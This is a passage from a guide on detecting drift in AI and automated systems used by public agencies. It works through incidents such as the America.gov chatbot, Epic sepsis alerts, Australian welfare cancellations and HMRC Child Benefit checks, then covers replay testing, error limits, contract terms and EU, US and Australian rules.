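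America.gov, the US government's chatbot for federal information and services, is the case most like an agency's own assistant and the least well explained. It launched on 29 September 2026 and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On the first day, it told reporters that official sources did not show that fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 presidential election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the answers began to change while the president was still speaking at the launch. The chatbot then replied that it couldn't answer "political questions".

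In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports that at about 9:15 the next morning the chatbot refused to answer questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. A colleague in Arkansas still got an answer about the election. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers on all three topics again.

The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes the cause of the refusals as unclear, although the headline on Weissert's article attributes them to the White House. Someone may have changed the instructions. Experts who spoke to Lotz also suggested that the questions were borderline and the model refused some of them by chance, that Gemini and Grok treated them differently, or that users were seeing stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours.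 The White House said only that it would continue to update the site.

Chance alone is a weak explanation for what Lotz saw. If the model refused each question half the time at random, three refusals in the morning followed by three answers in the afternoon would happen only once in 64 tries. A single change of instructions for all users doesn't fit either, because the colleague got an answer. Stored answers, a mix of models, or a change that reached users at different times would fit better.

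Stored answers also complicate outside testing. Someone who asks the same question 20 times in an hour may receive one stored reply 20 times, which is no better evidence than a single reply. Testers need to space identical questions more than two hours apart. The operator could settle the matter much faster from a complete log that marked stored replies.

### Sepsis alerts during the first Covid wave

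The Epic Sepsis Model is a predictive scoring tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked the nurses' reports against the model's scores. Using the same alert threshold, it compared the third week before each health system's first Covid case with the third week after.

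| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital per day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with an alert per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only to 14%. The number of alerts also grew by 43%, which a loss of healthier patients can't explain.

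Based on the average for all 24 hospitals, a cumulative sum chart with the settings from the earlier example (a 1-point allowance and a 5-point limit) would have raised an alarm about two weeks after the first case, at least a week before Michigan's pause. The chart would not have shown whether the extra alerts were correct, and the study did not measure this either. The nurses' reports showed that staff could no longer cope with the number of alerts, which the chart could not have shown.

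### A law that changed while the software stayed the same

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework can stop job seekers' income support when they repeatedly miss required activities. Wong and Mitchell explain in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that before 2022, officials had to cancel or reduce payments for persistent failures. The law then changed to let officials decide whether to cancel, but nobody updated the largely automated system for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

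The system cancelled payments for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found these cancellations unlawful. None of the 964 received the human decision that the law required, though some might have lost their payments anyway, because a human decision-maker could also have chosen to cancel them.

The employment department had developed the new law itself but took a long time to discover that its systems did not follow it. According to the summary of *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, part of the investigation was to find out why. Officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman about potentially unlawful cancellations on 27 November 2024, and the Australian Council of Social Services raised concerns nine days later.

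Repeating the system's original tests would not have revealed the fault, because the software still did what its designers had intended. A general sample of payment decisions would probably have missed it too, since there were only about 35 of these cancellations a month. But the fault affected every automatic cancellation, so a reviewer who checked any one of them against the new law would have seen that no official had made the decision. A log field for the decision-maker's name would have made the fault just as obvious.

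The headline on Wong and Mitchell's article recalls Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that averaged people's annual income across fortnights and demanded repayment of the supposed debts this produced. Robodebt harmed far more people, but it is not an example of drift. The averaging method was unlawful from the start and did not change, so comparing the scheme's later behaviour with its baseline would have found nothing wrong. The scheme needed a legal review and a test against correctly calculated debts before launch.

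### A check that disappeared after the pilot

HMRC, the UK's tax authority, matches Child Benefit claims with travel records to find people who have left the country. This is data matching rather than AI, but an AI assistant could easily fail in the same way. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a live pilot from March to December 2024. HMRC first checked its payroll tax records for evidence that claimants were still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. It then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants. According to ministers' answers in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, 933 of them, or 26%, turned out to be eligible.

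When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it left out the payroll check. It opened 23,794 enquiries before pausing to deal with the problems, and by January 2026 it had reinstated payments in 17,000 of those cases (71%), according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*.

The missing check probably explains only part of this increase. If the pilot had also skipped it, and everyone in the removed 12% was eligible, the eligible share would have been about 34%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because reinstatement may not always mean that HMRC confirmed eligibility, but the difference is large. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts* reports that HMRC had also made its letters and questionnaires longer and more complex, which may have stopped some eligible families from proving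 their case in time. Travel records were another weakness, especially for people from Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin.

Families who had lost their Child Benefit exposed the problem with the help of journalists. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* includes HMRC's apology and promise to check payroll records before contacting anyone. The restored check doesn't cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits, so errors may remain more common in those groups.

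Ministers first told Parliament that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" the check. On 19 November, they said HMRC had excluded it to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). An audit trail would have prevented this confusion. In their first answer, ministers also used the pilot's results to predict that most of the suspensions would prove correct, although the process that had produced those results no longer existed.

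HMRC could have found the problem with far fewer suspensions. If it had opened 500 enquiries and waited for the results, it would have expected about 130 eligible claimants, based on the pilot's rate of 26%. At the later rate, it would have found more than 350. As with appeals, a fair comparison would use the pilot's results after the same number of weeks. Telephone calls might have given an even earlier signal. HMRC had handled over 22,500 by February 2026, nearly one for every enquiry.

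### What the record leaves out

Incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has 46 reports on Tessa under *Cass*, nearly twice the number of off-message replies that NEDA acknowledged. A county benefits assistant that gave 25 people the wrong age limit would probably not appear there.

Official reporting of incidents is limited. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, an older article, notes that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's sepsis tool, but no formal system monitored its safety across sites. Nor did anyone have to report centrally when faulty AI affected a patient's care. Few agencies publish their monitoring results. The Australian and British cases are well documented largely because an ombudsman and a national auditor investigated them.

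Consumer products and predictive tools dominate the record partly because outsiders can study them. Millions of people use ChatGPT and can complain in public, and Kirgis and colleagues could test it without OpenAI's help. Predictive tools leave numerical scores that researchers can analyse years later, as they did after the fault in Allegheny County's scores. Amsterdam's Smart Check is well known because the city opened its records to journalists. Outsiders have none of these ways to study an assistant that only caseworkers can use, unless the agency logs its answers and publishes what it finds.

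The record excludes changes that nobody has noticed yet, so typical detection delays are probably longer than those in the table. It also excludes most of the faults that agencies' monitors caught early, because these rarely become news. The small number of statistical alarms in the table is therefore weak evidence that such alarms don't work.

| Incident | Cause of the change | What brought it to light | Delay |
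|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Supplier added generative answers | A user's screenshots | 5 to 17 months until withdrawal |
| GPT-4o | Supplier's update | User feedback and internal signals | 3 days |
| Claude models | Three faults in running the models | Users' complaints | 35 days until public notice |
| America.gov | Unclear | Journalists' repeated questions | Hours |
| Sepsis alerts | Different patients during Covid | Nurses' complaints | 3 to 4 weeks until the pause |
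| Australian job seekers | New law, old software | Officials' briefing to the Ombudsman | About 31 months |
| Child Benefit | Missing payroll check and other changes | Affected families and journalists | Up to 3 months until the pause |

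## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what to do

An alarm may have nothing to do with the assistant's answers, so an agency should start with the checks that take about an hour. One is to confirm that the log is complete. If the supplier's bill shows 12,000 requests for the month and the log holds only 9,000, the missing records may explain the alarm. Someone should also read about 20 of the records that set off the alarm, since totals can hide faults, as they did in the US tax service's chat reports.

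Holidays can cause false alarms if the log dates each referral by when a member of staff picks it up. After a Monday holiday, two days of referrals would appear on Tuesday, the referral share would double from 10% to 20%, and the cumulative sum chart from the earlier example would give an alarm that day. Dating referrals by the time of the request removes the problem.

A new office can have a similar effect. If it adds 100 requests a day to the existing 400, and the assistant refers 25% of them to staff instead of the usual 10%, the overall share rises to 13%. The chart gives an alarm within three days, although nothing has changed for the existing offices. The agency still has to find out whether the new office's clients get correct answers, because the original test may not have represented them.

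The next step is to run the probe set, which holidays and new offices can't affect. A clear fall in the score means the assistant has changed. If the score stays about the same, the cause is more likely to be the inputs, the rules or the staff, though the probe set may be too small to detect a change in the assistant.

### Four-way replay

The agency can replay logged requests to find out how much of a rise in errors comes from the assistant and how much from the requests. It draws one random sample from the baseline period and another from recent weeks, then runs both the old and the new assistant on each. Reviewers score all four sets of answers against reference answers for the same date, without knowing which assistant wrote them.

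| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 10% wrong | 17.5% wrong |
| New assistant | 12% wrong | 21% wrong |

The old assistant's figures come from the earlier example, in which hard questions rose from 20% to 50% of the total. The new assistant gets 6% of simple questions wrong instead of 5%, and 36% of hard ones instead of 30%. The overall error rate has now risen 11 percentage points, from 10% to 21%. The change in questions alone adds 7.5 points (17.5 − 10), and the change of assistant alone adds 2 (12 − 10). The remaining 1.5 points come from the two together, because the new assistant's error rate rose most on hard questions, which have become more common.

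Reporting those 1.5 points separately, instead of sharing them out as the Shapley method would, shows engineers that they should look at the hard questions.

The smaller parts are difficult to measure. With 1,000 requests in each sample, and the two assistants' marks differing on 8% of the old requests and 11.5% of the new ones, the margins of error are about 3.0 points for the inputs, 1.7 for the assistant and 2.7 for the two together. The agency could be confident about the effect of the inputs and fairly confident about the effect of the assistant, but the 1.5 points for the two together could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the agency would need about 6,700 requests in each sample.

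Running the old assistant on the old inputs checks the replay itself, because the agency can compare the new answers with those in the log. If reviewers find errors in 10% of the logged answers and 14% of the replayed ones, the agency has probably failed to restore something, such as the old document index, and shouldn't trust the other three figures yet.

### Rescoring after a rule change

The table scores every answer under the old rules. To measure how much a reform has added to the error rate, the agency scores the new assistant's answers to the recent requests again under the new rules. Of 1,000 such answers, 210 were wrong under the old rules. Suppose the reform changed the correct answer to 50 of the requests, and the assistant gives the old answer to 40 of these, the new answer to 5, and to the other 5 an answer that is wrong under both sets of rules. Then 10 of the 50 answers are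 wrong under the old rules and 45 under the new ones. The number of wrong answers rises from 210 to 245, so the rule change adds 3.5 percentage points and the current error rate is 24.5%.

If the assistant had instead given the new answer to 40 and the old one to 5, rescoring would have lowered the count by 35. The direction of the change therefore shows whether the assistant has kept up with the reform. The old rules still apply to claims from before the reform.

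### Swapping one component at a time

Replay can show that the new assistant is worse without showing which part is at fault. To find out, the agency can test the new assistant with one old component put back, and the old assistant with one new component added. In this invented example, every combination answers the same recent requests under the old rules. The complete new assistant gets 21% wrong and the complete old one gets 17.5% wrong.

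| Component swapped | New assistant with this old component | Old assistant with this new component |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 17.6% | 17.7% |
| Instructions | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| Documents | 21.2% | 17.3% |
| Settings | 20.8% | 17.6% |

Restoring either the old model or the old instructions removes the rise, so it was caused by the new model and the new instructions in combination. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might do no harm until a new model follows it so strictly that it leaves out exemptions. An agency that had made only the swaps in the middle column might have blamed the new model and gone back to the old one, when rewriting one instruction would have been enough.

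These comparisons need about 730 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. Testing ten versions of the assistant would produce 7,300 answers, too many for staff to mark. The agency can reduce the marking by first trying the swaps only on the requests that the old assistant got right and the new one got wrong, perhaps 55 of the 730. The new assistant will get some of these right on a second attempt by chance, so the agency also has to rerun it unchanged on the same requests. It should then test the chosen repair on all 730, in case the repair breaks answers that were correct before.

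The agency can't swap the supplier's servers or hidden instructions. If it restores all four components and the errors remain, the supplier has to investigate, as Anthropic did with the 2025 faults in the systems that ran its models.

### When the old model is no longer available

If the supplier has retired the old snapshot, the agency can't run the old assistant on the new inputs. It still has the old assistant's logged answers to the old inputs (10% wrong), and it can run the new assistant on both the old inputs (12% wrong) and the new ones (21% wrong). The agency can therefore attribute 2 points of the 11-point rise to the change of assistant, but it can't tell whether the other 9 come from the new inputs alone or from their combination with the new assistant. It also can't test whether restoring the old model would help.

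An agency can sometimes use the log to estimate the old assistant's error rate on the new mix of questions, by applying its error rates on simple and hard questions to that mix. But this assumes that the questions in each group are as hard as before, and it doesn't work for a new benefit, which the old assistant was never asked about. A better safeguard is to run the old and new models on the same live requests for a few weeks before the old one is retired, saving both sets of answers but showing users only one.

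Contract terms can prevent much of this difficulty. The supplier should agree to:

- keep each snapshot available for a fixed time after the agency stops using it, ideally until the deadline for appeals has passed
- give enough notice of retirement for a full comparison, say 90 days
- announce the date of every change to the model, its hidden instructions, its filters or the systems that run it, even if it expects no effect
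- return the exact model version with every answer
- let the agency keep its inputs, answers and logs in a usable format when the contract ends
- answer questions about a suspected fault within a few working days.

Official guidance covers only some of this. Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office (OMB), recommends in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21) that US federal agencies consider contract terms on performance monitoring and keep sufficient rights to government data. The memorandum does not mention access to retired versions. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*, a companion memorandum on buying AI tells agencies to pay attention to data portability and avoid costly dependence on one vendor.

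The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of such a system and the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, adds fines for breaking this rule. The duty does not yet apply. Until it does, a small agency may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it could buy jointly with other agencies, or use an open-weight model and store its own copy.

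### Limits fixed in advance

An agency should set limits on errors before launch and name someone with the authority to act on them. If it waits for an alarm to decide how many errors are too many, it will be tempted to choose a limit that lets the service continue. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight and calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a route for escalation.

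The limits below are invented, for a benefits assistant with a baseline error rate of 10%.

| Finding | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm, but no known errors | Check the log, run the probe set and review 100 recent answers | Two working days |
| New version at least 3 points worse on the same requests | Return to the old version, or restore the component at fault | One working day |
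| More than 15% of answers on one topic wrong | Send that topic to staff | Same day |
| An answer that could endanger a life or stop someone's income | Block that kind of answer and search the log for others | Same day |
| More than 25% of all answers wrong | Suspend the assistant unless the alternative is worse | Same day |

The limits have to suit the precision of the measurements. A limit of 11% would be of little use to an agency whose monthly estimate has a margin of error of 3 points. The strength of evidence required should also depend on the action. Returning to an earlier version takes little effort and is easy to undo, so the agency can do it on a suspicion, whereas suspending the whole service usually calls for firmer evidence. A possible danger to life is an exception, because waiting for certainty could do more harm than a false alarm.

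In the replay example, returning to the old assistant would lower the error rate only from 21% to 17.5%, because most of the rise came from the inputs. Returning to it could also restore the outdated policy pages. Limiting the assistant to simple questions and sending the hard ones to staff would lower the error rate further, to 6% of the questions it answered, but staff would have to take over half of the requests.

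### The harm of withdrawing a service

People still need answers after an assistant is suspended. Out of 1,000 questions, an assistant with an error rate of 21% answers 210 wrongly. Suppose that without it, 600 of those questions reach staff, who get 8% (48) wrong, and the other 400 get no answer in time. Suspension then prevents 162 wrong answers, but it does more harm than good if more than about 40% of the 400 people without an answer suffer as much as someone with a wrong one.

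A confident wrong answer may do more harm than no answer, because it gives the person less reason to ask elsewhere. Which harm is greater also depends on the topic, which is a good reason to suspend part of a service before the whole. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers did better with even the least accurate chatbots than with none, so withdrawing a poor tool could have increased their mistakes.

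US policy allows for this trade-off. Vought tells federal agencies to stop a high-impact use of AI that doesn't meet the minimum safeguards. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary of the reasons.

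Suspending the assistant does less harm if there is a fallback. A hospital can have nurses practise triage without the assistant, and a benefits office can keep its manual up to date and plan for extra telephone staff. Without a fallback, the assistant becomes harder to switch off the longer a service relies on it.

### Reopening past decisions

Fixing the assistant does not help people who have already received a wrong decision. If the cause is specific, the agency can use the log to identify them. In the SNAP example, it could search for every answer that cited the old page on time limits, then select the people aged 55 to 64. It should also search by age and topic, because the model may have produced the same wrong answer from its training data without citing the page.

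General inaccuracy leaves no such marker. Suppose the assistant got worse on one topic, and 3,000 decisions relied on it for that topic. Deciding them all again would take 700 hours at 14 minutes per case, the time students needed in the Los Angeles court project. If a random sample suggests that 20% are wrong, deciding them all again would correct about 600 and is clearly worthwhile. If only 1% are wrong, it would correct about 30, and the agency might start with the riskiest cases and offer everyone else a review. In either case, people who have lost income or medical care should come first.

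Where the agency can identify an error, it should correct the decision itself. Inviting people to appeal is cheaper but leaves out those who seldom appeal. The agency should write to each person affected, explaining in plain language what went wrong, what it has changed, and whether they need to do anything. If the deadline for appeals has passed, the agency should extend it where the law allows.

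Some reopened cases will turn out to involve overpayments. The programme's rules may require the agency to recover the money even though its own assistant caused the error. The agency should settle whether it will recover overpayments before it writes to anyone, since a letter that offers a correction and leads to a debt would discourage people from responding.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between a system's provider and its deployer. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. An agency that buys a finished triage product is therefore a deployer, but one that builds a benefits assistant on a rented model and launches it under its own name is also the provider.

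The duties below apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those that triage emergency patients. A chatbot that only explains published guidance is probably not high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
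| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop use and notify others if there is a serious risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after launch | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

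Articles 12, 19 and 26 were also due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the new start date is 2 August 2028.

The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Articles 72 and 73, so the two articles probably have nothing to apply to before December 2027. Systems already in service when the postponed rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A new language model might well count as a significant change, which gives agencies another reason to insist on being told about one.

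Once Article 73 applies to a system, the supplier has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline can run from the day the agency becomes aware of the incident, even if the supplier hears later. Under draft European Commission guidance, the agency must inform the supplier within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* says that if the supplier doesn't answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the agency.

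Article 73 could also complicate a rollback. Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An agency should therefore save the complete configuration and make sure the authorities know before it changes anything. The agency can stop using the system without waiting, because that doesn't alter it. The provider may send an incomplete first report.

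The six-month minimum for logs is too short for replaying baseline requests when an alarm comes in the second year.

The amendment also affects whether agencies can check for drift within ethnic groups or among disabled people. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, but does not require them to. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. That could prevent an agency from comparing results with the original baseline a year later, unless it has kept aggregate error rates for each group.

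### US, Australian and medical-device rules

Vought's memorandum makes federal agencies responsible for monitoring "high-impact" AI, even if a supplier runs the model. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Vought presumes that this includes AI used to decide on benefits, diagnose patients or assess their risk. Monitoring must be designed to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment" and changes in its context or data, which covers most forms of drift. An agency without access to the model must test it in other ways before launch, such as by sending it questions and observing the answers.

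Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still relies on the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI. But the memorandum sets no limit on errors and no schedule for testing, and it requires periodic human review only "where feasible". It also lets each agency decide which of its uses of AI are high-impact, which allowed the veterans' health service to apply the stricter rules to its scribe but not to its chat tools. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, which run SNAP.

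Australia's technical standard for government AI mentions drift by name. In Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, agencies must:

- test periodically after deployment and have a clear framework for managing problems (criterion 128)
- monitor the system as its operating procedures specify, and ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene (129)
- monitor performance and drift against pre-defined metrics (130)
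- monitor the health of the system, including errors in its logs (131)
- monitor safety, including harmful inputs and outputs (132).

These criteria fit the methods described so far better than the American rules do, but they leave the metrics and limits to each agency.

Triage software may also be a medical device, depending on its intended purpose. In the EU, the device's manufacturer must then monitor it after sale and report serious incidents under Regulation 2017/745. To avoid duplicate reports, Article 73 of the AI Act requires a separate report for such devices only when an incident breaches duties that protect fundamental rights. In the US, under 21 CFR Part 803, hospitals must themselves report to both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. A general chat tool that staff use for triage on their own initiative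 may fall outside these rules, because nobody intended it as a device.

### Where responsibility is unclear

These reporting duties all work best for a single serious event. A rise in wrong benefits answers from 10% to 21% may harm hundreds of people without any one case that an agency would recognise as a serious incident. Rao and colleagues list as an open question who should monitor a deployed system.

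An alarm is also harder to investigate because the agency and its supplier hold different information. The agency has the case outcomes and the staff who can judge an answer, while the supplier knows what changed in the model. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier, as the "provider", to analyse performance data that "may be provided by deployers" such as the agency. Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant", which leaves room for dispute about whether they must report routine error rates. If a third company supplies the underlying model, it may have no direct contract with the agency. The agency's contracts should state who runs each test, who receives the results, and who can order a rollback.

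Responsibility for past decisions is even less clear. Vought requires access to human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests channels for contesting outcomes. Neither tells an agency to look for other people who received the same wrong answer, and the EU's AI Act does not expressly require this either. Administrative law may require the agency to correct an unlawful decision, but someone has to find the decision first.
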